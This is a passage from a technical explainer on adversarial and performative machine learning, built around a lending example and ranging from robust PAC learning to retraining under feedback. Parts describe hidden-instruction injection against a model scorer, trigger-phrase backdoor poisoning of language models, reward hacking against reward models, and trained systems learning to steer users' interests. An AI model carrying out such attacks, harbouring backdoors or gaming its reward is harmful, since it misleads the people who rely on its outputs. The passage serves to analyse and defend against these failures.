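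In the lender's example, a hidden instruction that works would let every applicant meet any threshold with almost no effort. The score would then carry no information, so the lender could only approve everyone, and be wrong about 60% of them, or reject everyone, and be wrong about 40%. The remedy is to make this kind of manipulation harder, for instance by removing hidden text before the model reads the document. Applicants can still tailor the visible text to the model, but that takes more effort and a human reader can see the result.

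Developers of language models also have an incentive to game public leaderboards, because customers and investors use them to compare models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few large companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and then published only the best result. This raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. If ten equally good versions receive scores with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. A leaderboard could prevent this by publishing the result of every version tested.

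## What changes when an adversary seeks errors?

As the earlier example of the fraudster showed, a low average error rate gives little protection against someone who finds one mistake and repeats it. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, works out how little. If the model errs on a share r of ordinary cases, an attacker who submits such cases one after another needs 1/r attempts on average to find a mistake. If he then keeps submitting that case, a model that always gives the same answer to the same input errs every time. Over m attempts, the error rate is about

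(m − 1/r) / m

With r = 2% and 10,000 attempts, the attacker finds a mistake after about 50 attempts, and the error rate over all 10,000 is 99.5%. If a lender's model errs on only 0.1% of ordinary applications, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to find the first mistake, but 90% of the 10,000 decisions are still wrong, and that share approaches 100% as the attack continues. To keep the share of wrong decisions to 5% over 10,000 attempts, the lender would need an ordinary error rate of about 0.01%. Goodfellow believes that on many tasks no fixed model can be that accurate, because the correct answer is too uncertain.

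Randomizing a model's answers gives only limited protection. If the model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one on even a single input, an attacker who keeps submitting that input causes errors more than half the time.

The lender can instead limit the number of attempts. With r = 0.1% and ten attempts, the attacker has a 1% chance of finding any mistake. How well such a limit works depends on what happens to the attacker after a failed attempt. In Goodfellow's examples, a person who tries to fool face recognition at a guarded entrance risks arrest with each failure, while someone trying to get a fake image past a detector can upload many candidates anonymously and learn from each answer. The limit also gives little protection if the attacker has a copy of the model to practise on.

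### Robust risk

Most of the theory considers a different attacker, who cannot choose the case but can alter it. Let U(x) be the set of inputs into which the attacker can turn x. The robust risk of a model h is the worst loss over U(x), averaged over cases from D. For classification this means

robust risk = probability, over (x, y) drawn from D, that h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x)

For images, U(x) often contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by no more than a small amount. If U(x) contains only x, the robust risk equals the ordinary risk.

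In the lender's example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and applicants with at least 0.6 repay. Suppose an attacker can shift any score by up to 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 has an ordinary risk of zero but a robust risk of 20%, because the attacker can move anyone between 0.5 and 0.7 across the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.7 does not reduce the robust risk. It removed all errors when applicants gamed the model because the qualified applicants raised their own scores, but robust risk also counts changes that hurt qualified applicants, such as false information from someone who wants the lender to lose good customers. At a threshold of 0.7, the attacker can get every qualified applicant between 0.6 and 0.8 rejected, which is again 20% of all applicants.

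### Learning a robust model

A natural way to learn a robust model is to minimise the robust training error, which counts a past loan as an error if any allowed change to it would make the model's prediction wrong. Adversarial training, the defence that has worked best in practice, approximates this. For ordinary risk, minimising training error is enough whenever the class has finite VC dimension. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that minimising robust training error can fail even for a class of VC dimension 1, however many examples the learner has, and that so can every other proper learner, meaning one that always returns a model from the class.

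Their construction resembles the decimal codes from the gaming example. In a lending version, there are 300 kinds of applicants, all of whom repay. Each of the lender's models approves all 300 unaltered applications, but for exactly 100 of the kinds it wrongly rejects an altered application, which we call a weak spot. There is one model for every choice of 100 kinds, and no two models share a weak spot. This class of models has VC dimension 1, because labeling two applications in all four ways would require one model that rejects both and another that rejects only the first, and these two would share a weak spot.

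Now suppose that only 200 of the kinds ever apply. One model has all its weak spots among the other 100, so its robust risk is zero. The lender has 100 past loans and picks a model with no weak spots among the kinds it has seen, so the model's robust training error is zero. The lender's records are missing at least 100 kinds that apply, along with the 100 that never apply, and the lender cannot tell them apart. On average, at least half of the model's 100 weak spots fall on kinds that apply, so its average robust risk is at least 25% (50 out of 200). More loans would solve this problem, but the full proof combines such classes of every size, so no number of loans is enough for all of them.

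The lender can avoid this difficulty by taking the majority vote of any three of its models. Each altered application is a weak spot of at most one model, so the majority approves every one. The vote has no weak spots, so it is not in the class, where every model has 100.

Montasser and colleagues show that, for any set of allowed changes, every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable by an improper learner, which may return a predictor from outside the class. Their learner trains models on small parts of the data and combines them by a vote. Up to logarithmic factors, their 2019 bound on the number of examples needed is d × d*/ε, where d is the VC dimension and d* is the dual VC dimension. The dual VC dimension exchanges the roles of models and inputs. It is the largest number of models such that, for every subset of them, some input is approved by every model in that subset and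 by no others. For linear scorecards d* is about as large as d, but for some classes it is 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 32,767 for d = 14, so the bound can be exponential in d.

Two papers from 2026 remove the exponential factor d*. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) does so when some model in the class has zero robust risk. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proves the same result and extends it to the agnostic case, where no such model need exist. In both settings, robust learning needs no more examples in the worst case than ordinary PAC learning, up to constant factors, whatever changes the attacker can make.

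The learner of Hanneke and Shaeiri includes each loan in a subset with probability ½, minimises the robust training error on that subset, and takes a vote of the models from all subsets. To bound the vote's errors, they leave out each of m loans in turn. Let q be the number of loans for which some allowed change causes an error in the vote of the models trained without that loan. Their argument for the case where some model in the class has no robust errors has three steps.

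1. For each of the q loans, pick an altered version that fools the vote. At least half of the models that never saw the loan are wrong about it, and these make up at least a quarter of all models. An averaging argument then shows that at least one model in sixteen is wrong about a fifth or more of the q altered versions.
2. A model is right about every altered version of a loan in its own training subset. A model that makes a particular set of q/5 or more errors must therefore have missed all of those loans, which is true of at most a share 2^(−q/5) of the subsets.
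3. A class of VC dimension d can make at most (eq/d)^d different sets of errors on q applications. The sixteenth of all models from step 1 must fit into that many sets, each no larger than step 2 allows. This is impossible if q exceeds 60d.

The vote's robust risk on a new case is therefore at most 60d/m on average. With d = 14 and m = 84,000 loans, the bound is 1%.

Computing time is now the obstacle, because no lender can train a model on every subset of 84,000 loans. Training on a random selection of subsets is enough, but the number of training runs grows with d*. Montasser proves that, for some classes, any learner that uses robust training as a ready-made routine needs d* runs. With fewer, it has at least a one-in-three chance of a robust risk above 20% on some problem, even with unlimited data. By contrast, a vote of three models is enough in ordinary PAC learning.

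The equal data requirements also hold only in the worst case over all distributions. On a particular distribution, robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues cite a case with two bell-shaped clouds of points where ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples, while robust learning needs a number that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of features. In practice, adversarially trained models often have much higher robust error on new data than on the training data. Further training can reduce robust error on the training data while increasing it on new data, which researchers call robust overfitting. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that having several adversarially trained models vote might narrow this gap, but they leave the question to future work.

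### When the threat model is wrong

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In robust learning, the set U(x) encodes most of that description and must be given to the learner in advance. A low robust risk gives no assurance about changes outside the set. The abstaining learners described earlier need no such set, but they require a batch of the new cases and may abstain on many of them.

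In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) compared the standard threat model with practice, using their full access to deployed systems with millions of users. Most of the attackers who mattered could not make tiny changes to a model's input, but were free to make larger ones. Evtimov and colleagues concluded that no known defence gave a guarantee against the attacks most likely to occur.

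Many of the weaknesses they found came from the way ordinary program code combined the outputs of several models, not from any single model, so more accurate models would not have removed them. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it had to process data very different from anything in their training sets. Bottou described this problem with weak contracts, but here someone may cause the failure on purpose.

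The team also found that attacks rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even when the attacker had complete knowledge of the system. They therefore recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs, and that designers try to make attacks harder, since they usually cannot prevent them entirely. A lender that limits the number of applications per person follows the same principle.

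Academic attacks often rely on gradients, which describe how a model's output changes with each part of its input. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), industry and academic researchers working together could not identify any real attacker who had calculated gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks on network intrusion detection systems. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had presented as real-world cases. Some were demonstrations by academics without malice, and others would not have achieved a realistic attacker's goals.

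The absence of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because successful attackers have little reason to report their methods. Much of this work predates the wide use of language models, which attackers can try to manipulate by how they word a request. A small change to a pixel has no obvious equivalent in text, so the standard choice of U(x) is even harder to justify for text.

Even if U(x) contains the right changes, robust risk is still an average over starting cases. If it is 0.1%, an attacker who can choose where to start may still find one vulnerable case and use it repeatedly. Goodfellow makes this objection to adversarial training and to certified defences, which prove that a model's answer stays the same under all changes in U(x). He recommends research on models that keep changing after deployment, so that an attack that worked once may not work again, but says nobody can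 yet verify in advance that a training algorithm will keep producing reliable updates. A lender that updated its model after every application would make repeated attacks harder, but its hold-out test would no longer apply to the model it was using.

### Corrupted training data

An attacker can also add or alter training examples, which researchers call poisoning. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) note in *SoK* that such attacks are common against systems, such as spam filters, that learn from data they receive in use.

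In 1993, Michael Kearns and Ming Li published a limit on what any learner can achieve under such an attack. In their malicious-noise model, the attacker replaces each training example with probability β by anything he likes. A learner cannot guarantee an error rate of ε unless

β < ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 5%, the corrupted share has to be below 4.8%.

The reason is that false records can cancel out genuine ones. Suppose the lender has 1,000 genuine loan records and 50 false ones, so that 4.8% are false. Fifty of the genuine borrowers were self-employed, and all of them repaid. The attacker's 50 false records show self-employed borrowers who defaulted. Now suppose instead that the 50 genuine self-employed borrowers defaulted and the false records show 50 who repaid. The lender sees the same records in both cases, so whatever its model predicts for self-employed applicants, who make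 up 5% of all applicants, is wrong in one case. Collecting more data does not help as long as the attacker controls the same share of it.

A recent experiment seems to show that far smaller shares of poisoned training data are dangerous. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared.

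The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the effect was about equally strong. Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset, gave a similar result. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the effect of a given number of poisoned ones.

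The two results concern different kinds of damage, so they are consistent even though the share of 0.00016% is about 30,000 times smaller than 4.8%. Kearns and Li consider an attacker who raises the average error on D. In the lending example, the attacker needs 50 false records because 50 genuine ones contradict them. With only five genuine self-employed borrowers, five false records would be enough, but the resulting error rate would be 0.5%.

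If a trigger phrase never occurs in genuine text, no clean document contradicts the poisoned ones, however many the developer adds. Average error on ordinary text hardly changes either, and in the fine-tuning experiments the models behaved normally when the trigger was absent. As Papernot and colleagues point out, a model can therefore meet the PAC guarantee and still be wrong about nearly everything in a region to which D assigns almost no probability. The attacker can later give the deployed model inputs from that region by including the phrase.

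The theory therefore allows an attack that needs a fixed number of documents, but it does not predict that 250 are enough. That number applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. To make a model worse on ordinary text, an attacker would still have to outweigh the clean examples.

The difference matters for judging how much access is dangerous. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to control about 0.27% of a widely used training dataset. By Kearns and Li's formula, control of that share only rules out guarantees of error rates below about 0.27%. But the same share is well over a thousand times what was enough to attack the largest model in the experiment.

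Adding clean data does not reliably weaken the effect of poisoned data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports several settings in which mixing in clean examples strengthened the effect of the poisoned ones. The paper concludes that someone who checks examples one at a time may underestimate what a model will learn from the whole dataset.

It is less clear how long such effects last. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a related effect, but they did not test whether the effects survive post-training, the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) did follow its models through post-training, and found that the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts at the lower poisoning rates. These runs used a single random seed and tested a different behaviour,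 so they do not show that post-training would have removed the effects in the earlier study.

### An optimiser without intent

Training can seek out a model's errors even when nobody wants the model to fail. Developers of language models often collect people's comparisons between answers and train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model can be accurate on typical answers and still overrate a few unusual ones, and training for a high score tends to find them. This is another example of Goodhart's law, but here an optimisation algorithm finds the errors instead of the applicants.

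Suppose the true quality of ordinary answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. One answer in a thousand has a flaw that makes it worthless, but the reward model scores it 2. A hold-out test on random answers would find an error rate of only 0.1%. A program then generates multiple answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

| Answers generated | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
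|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 1.99 | 0.01 |

Choosing from 30 answers greatly improves quality. With 1,000, the program has probably found a flawed answer, and with 5,000 it almost certainly has. The score rises throughout, so the developer cannot tell from it when quality starts to fall.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which further increasing the proxy reward (here the reward model's score) reduces the true reward. The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023. They trained language models against reward models and used a separate, fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges to measure true reward cheaply. They measured how far training had moved a language model from its starting point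 using the KL divergence K, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The gold reward first rose in proportion to √K, so doubling the early gain took four times the divergence. It later declined. Because the gold reward was itself a model's score, the experiment shows the shape of the curve more reliably than the point at which human judges would notice a decline.

Later work has found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The effect of scale is less consistent. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports in its review of earlier studies that larger reward models led to higher gold scores, while language model size made little difference in the 2023 experiments, which covered only two sizes. With one direct method, a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter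 model. But in other experiments with faulty rewards, more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. A developer therefore cannot assume that a larger model will solve the problem or make it worse.

Repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Gao and colleagues found no clear law for how the over-optimisation curve depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examines the most improvement that a given number of comparisons can support, whatever method the developer uses. An answer would be the counterpart of the sample-size bounds in PAC learning.

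A theoretical result limits any such guarantee. Two reward functions, such as a true reward and its proxy, are unhackable if raising the average of one never lowers the average of the other. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a proof that, when a system may choose among all possible random behaviours, this holds only if one of the functions is constant or both rank all behaviours identically. Otherwise the system can always shift a little probability from behaviour that scores better on the true reward to behaviour that scores better on the proxy.

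A useful guarantee therefore has to restrict the search, for instance by capping K or the number of answers in the table. The right cap depends on how often the reward model is wrong about answers the search will reach, and a random sample includes few such answers. To stop near 30 in the table, a developer would have to ask people to judge the chosen answers during the search.

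## What happens when predictions change the data?

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts even if nobody tries to game the model. Suppose a lender's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the lender charges her a high interest rate. The higher payments then make her more likely to default. Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts, whether through gaming or, as here, through the lender's response.

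Performative predictions can be self-negating or self-fulfilling, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents this. If a model predicts that a patient will almost certainly die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. A test of accuracy counts the first prediction as an error, although it helped the patient, and the second as a success, although it may have caused the death.

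### Can a public forecast come true?

Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), he reasoned that people act on any forecast with enough authority and reach, which changes the outcome and invalidates the forecast.

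In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (on prices) and Herbert Simon (on elections) replied that a forecaster could allow for people's reactions to the forecast. Suppose a candidate would win 70% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but a published forecast draws voters to the underdog. If the forecast is ŷ, the candidate's share is R(ŷ) = 0.9 − 0.5ŷ. A forecast of 70% then leads to a share of 55%, but a forecast of 60% leads to a share of 60%.

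Some correct forecast exists whenever R is continuous. Vote shares lie between 0 and 1, so R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1. The difference R(ŷ) − ŷ is therefore at least 0 at ŷ = 0 and at most 0 at ŷ = 1. Because the difference is continuous, it must equal 0 for some ŷ between 0 and 1, inclusive, and that forecast comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of several quantities.

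If R is discontinuous, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the candidate's supporters stay at home whenever a forecast gives the candidate at least 50%, so the candidate gets 40% after those forecasts and 60% after any lower one. Every possible forecast is then wrong. Even when R is continuous, the argument shows only that a correct forecast exists. It gives no way to find one without knowing R, and the resulting outcome may be bad.

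### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into learning theory. They replaced the fixed distribution D with the distribution map D(θ) described earlier. Let Risk(θ, D) be the risk of model θ on distribution D. The performative risk of a model is its risk on the distribution that its own deployment produces:

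PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data that it would produce if deployed. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower risk when both are evaluated on the data that the stable model produces.

A lender can check whether a model is stable by deploying it, waiting for the outcomes and training the best model it can on them. If the new model does no better on those outcomes than the deployed one, the deployed one is stable. The lender cannot check whether the model is optimal in this way, because loans made under one model do not show how borrowers would have behaved under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the lender sees nothing that contradicts its model even if a much better one exists.

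The check also shows that a stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. Will a lender that keeps retraining arrive at such a model? Suppose it uses a single number, θ, to predict how many dollars each of its many branches will write off per $100 lent. When it predicts higher write-offs, it charges more interest, and more borrowers default as a result. The average write-off is 10 + εθ, where ε is the strength of the feedback. If the lender minimises squared error, its best prediction is the average it has just observed, so each retraining replaces θ with 10 + εθ. The table starts from θ = 0.

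| Feedback ε | First three retrained predictions | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5 | They tend to 20 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4 | They grow without limit |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5 | They swing back and forth and tend to 6.67 |

The last row would apply if the lender supervised its loans more closely when it predicted high write-offs, which would reduce the write-offs. In the first row, 20 is stable because a lender that predicts 20 observes an average of 20. With ε = 1.2, the equation θ = 10 + 1.2θ also has a solution, −50, but retraining moves away from it.

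### When retraining converges

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining settles down. It depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits the reaction to a new model. If the parameters change by a distance r, the data distribution changes by at most εr. The theorem measures this change by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
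- The smoothness β limits how strongly the data affect training. If a data point moves by a distance r, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most βr.
- The strong convexity γ is a minimum curvature. As a function of the parameters, the loss curves upwards at least as much as a parabola with second derivative γ.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. After k rounds, the distance to that model is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the starting distance. For the lender's squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that the feedback strength ε is below 1. With ε = 0.5, each round halves the distance to the stable prediction, from 20 to 10, then 5, then 2.5.

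The proof compares what happens when a lender retrains from two different models, θ and φ. We write G(θ) and G(φ) for the retrained models and assume for simplicity that neither lies at the edge of the allowed range.

1. G(φ) has the lowest risk on D(φ), so the gradient of that risk at G(φ) is zero.
2. D(θ) differs from D(φ) by at most ε times the distance between θ and φ. By smoothness, the gradient at G(φ) on D(θ) is therefore at most εβ times that distance.
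3. On D(θ) the gradient is zero at G(θ), and strong convexity makes it grow by at least γ per unit of distance from there. The gradient at G(φ) is therefore at least γ times the distance between G(θ) and G(φ).

Steps 2 and 3 show that G(θ) and G(φ) are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as θ and φ. If this factor is below 1, each retraining brings any two models closer together, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, they all converge to a single point.

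Convergence can be slow when the feedback is close to the limit. With ε = 0.5, the lender's prediction is within $0.10 of its final value after eight rounds. With ε = 0.8, the final value is $50, and getting within $0.10 of it takes 28 rounds. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that borrowers may need years to adapt to a new lending model, so 28 rounds could take longer than the lender stays in business.

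The theorem also assumes that the lender knows each distribution exactly. In the original version for finite samples, the number of new cases needed in each round grows exponentially with the number of features. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later results for methods that adjust the model slightly after each new case. These methods converge under essentially the same condition on ε and don't need such large samples.

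Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions is dropped. The case ε = 1.2 illustrates this for strong feedback. Their example without strong convexity uses a loss of yθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y equal to εθ. If the current θ is positive, so is y, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Once the model moves there, y becomes negative and the loss is lowest at θ = 1. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the feedback. This happens because the loss has no curvature, so a tiny change in the data can move the best model from one end of the range to the other.

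If the distribution map jumps, no finite sensitivity ε exists, and there may be no stable model either. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½, and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome then makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1. Jumps are likely wherever an institution acts on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and cites evidence from Wisconsin that the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

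### Learning and steering

Even when retraining converges, it may not arrive at the best model. Keep ε = 0.5, but suppose that higher interest rates also make write-offs more erratic, so that their variance across branches is c + 2θ for some constant c. Retraining still tends to 20, because the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average whatever the variance. The performative risk is

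PR(θ) = (10 + 0.5θ − θ)² + c + 2θ

The squared term is the gap between the average write-off and the prediction, and the rest is the variance. The minimum is at θ = 16.

| Prediction | Average write-off | Squared gap | Variance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (stable) | 20 | 0 | c + 40 | c + 40 |
| 16 (optimal) | 18 | 4 | c + 32 | c + 36 |

The lower prediction is wrong on average, but it leads to lower interest rates and so to outcomes that are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two effects. If the current data come from model φ and the lender is considering model θ, then

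PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the risk of the new model on current data, and reducing it is called learning. The term in brackets is the change in risk because the new model changes the data, and reducing it is called steering. If the lender moves from 20 to 16, the first term is c + 56, which is 16 more than the risk of the current model. The steering term is −20, so the risk falls by 4 overall.

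The lender would not discover this through ordinary testing or retraining. The prediction of 16 would look clearly worse in a test on existing loans. If the lender deployed it anyway and then retrained, the new data would average 18, and further retraining would give 19, 19.5 and eventually 20 again.

Steering happens to benefit borrowers in this example, since they pay less interest. An example from Perdomo and colleagues, adapted here to lending, has a worse result. A lender serves two equally large groups. For some θ, it predicts that members of group A repay with probability ½ + θ and members of group B with probability ½ − θ. The true probabilities are 0.7 + 0.25θ for group A and 0.3 − 0.25θ for group B. They depend on θ because borrowers with better predictions get cheaper loans, which are easier to repay.

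The stable model predicts about 77% for group A and 23% for group B, and both figures are correct. The optimal model predicts 90% and 10%, while the true rates under it are 80% and 20%. But its squared error is lower (0.170 compared with 0.179), because outcomes are easier to predict when the true rates are closer to 0 or 1. The lender gains accuracy by exaggerating the difference between the groups, which widens it and causes more members of group B to default. Performative risk measures only how well a model predicts, so a model that minimises it may harm the people it makes predictions about.

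When feedback is weak, it matters little whether a model is stable or optimal. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. When feedback is strong, an optimal model can be hard to find, because the performative risk may have several local minima even if the loss function has only one. To find one, a lender would have to try out different models or estimate how borrowers respond to them.

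### Can training reward steering by accident?

Ordinary retraining ignores the steering term because it treats the current data as fixed. But a lender can favour steering unintentionally. If it uses a prediction of 16 in one region and 20 in another, waits for borrowers to respond, and keeps whichever prediction had the smaller error, it will keep 16. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this kind of selection has the same effect inside a training method.

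In the first test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is no longer random in the next round. Steering the data this way therefore reduces accuracy now but improves it later. Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent kept making accurate predictions and did not steer the data.

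Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to steer, because copies that had steered in earlier rounds had easier numbers to predict and so were less likely to be replaced.

The second test is a game in which a program that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. The training method counts only the current round's points, so the program should never cooperate. The basic method passed again, but adding population-based training often led to cooperation.

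Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward following each action, also failed in three of five runs, without any selection among copies. The program seldom switched actions, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, and the method counted the reward from the old action toward the new one. A developer therefore cannot rule out steering just by setting a training method to ignore future rewards.

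The third experiment simulated a news recommender in which showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster than ordinary training did. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Because these effects on users were built into the simulation, it can't be used to estimate how much real recommenders change their users. It shows that two training methods with the same measure of success can differ in how much they change users.

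As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every round. A program that cooperates then loses half a point, but the next program to arrive gets the full point, so selection no longer favours cooperation. In the first two tests, swapping reduced steering almost to the level of ordinary training, although programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was frequent. It did not work well in the news simulation. A lender could rotate competing models among its regions in the same way, provided that events in one region do not affect the others.

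### Beyond weak feedback

The retraining theorem covers only feedback weaker than γ/β. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that when εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. Computer scientists doubt that an efficient algorithm for this exists. The result is about models with many parameters, but a lender with only one number to choose can find a stable value by solving one equation.

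Two papers from 2026 avoid this difficulty in different ways. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes a simple form of response, in which the average outcome for an input x is s(x) + εh(x). Here h(x) is the deployed model's prediction, and s(x) is a "stable signal" that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. The lender example has this form, with s = 10.

Hardt adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the training loss. Retraining then replaces each prediction h with (s + εh)/(1 + δ), and it converges whenever the feedback strength ε is below 1 + δ. With ε = 1.2 and δ = 1, the lender's successive predictions are 5, 8 and 9.8, and they approach 12.5. Without the penalty, they grew without limit.

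However, the penalty makes the predictions too low. When the lender predicts 12.5, the average write-off is 25. If the lender tried to correct this by setting its interest rates for a prediction of 25, the average write-off would rise to 40. If the feedback is equally strong for everyone, the penalised predictions are proportional to s(x), so they are still useful for ranking applicants. Otherwise, the ranking can change too.

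Under the same assumption, a lender needs only two rounds of retraining to calculate the stable prediction. With ε = 0.5, its predictions are 0, 10 and 15. The first change is 10 and the second is 5, so the feedback is 5/10 = 0.5 and the stable prediction is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. This calculation fails if something else changes between rounds. If a recession began after the first round, for example, the second change would combine its effect with the model's.

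Farina and Perdomo make no assumption about how people respond, and they do not require a single stable model. Their lender keeps a list of models and picks one at random each time it deploys. This mixture of models is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. A learner's regret is its total loss over a sequence of cases minus the total loss of the best fixed model on the same cases. Farina and Perdomo prove that any learning method with low regret yields a stable mixture. After T rounds, no fixed model can beat the uniform mixture of the T deployed models by more than the regret divided by T, on average over the random draws of data.

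The proof relies on regret guarantees holding for any sequence of cases, even one in which each case depends on the model just deployed. Here the cases come from the distributions that the deployed models produce. Apart from sampling noise, the average regret therefore equals the amount by which the best fixed model would beat the mixture on the data the mixture produces.

In the earlier example, the outcome is 0 after a prediction of at least ½ and 1 after any lower one. If the lender retrains on only the latest outcome, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1. If it retrains on all past outcomes instead, starting from a prediction of 1, it predicts 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, and the predictions approach ½. About half the outcomes are then 0 and half are 1, and no fixed prediction does better on them than ½. After 1,000 rounds, Farina and Perdomo's bound limits the possible improvement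 to 0.008.

A stable prediction can still lead to a harmful outcome. Suppose the lender with ε = 1.2 cannot write off more than $100 per $100 lent. Retraining gives predicted losses of 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4, 99.3 and then 100, where it stops. The lender now predicts that it will lose everything and charges interest rates that make this happen. Its prediction is stable and, because it has no error, also performatively optimal. It is also the only correct forecast, whose existence the 1954 argument guarantees.

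### Slow reactions and shared customers

A distribution map describes the data after everyone has finished reacting, and it assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Kehrenberg and colleagues also review "stateful" models, in which the new distribution also depends on the previous one. Suppose ε = 0.5 but only half the effect of a new interest rate appears in each round. If the prediction and the average write-off both start at 10, the average rises to 12.5, 14.4 and 15.8 over the next three rounds. It still approaches 20, but more slowly.

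Slow reactions also make the stability check less reliable. A lender that deploys a prediction of 10 and checks after one round finds an average of 12.5. If the lender kept the same prediction, the average would eventually reach 15. The lender may conclude that its model is close to stable when borrowers have not finished reacting.

Lenders that compete for the same customers also change each other's data. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives conditions under which several decision-makers who keep retraining converge to a stable combination of models. For a single decision-maker, these conditions reduce to those of the original theorem. Farina and Perdomo also extend their own result to several decision-makers, showing that if every lender uses a method with low regret, the mixture of all their past choices is stable for each of them.

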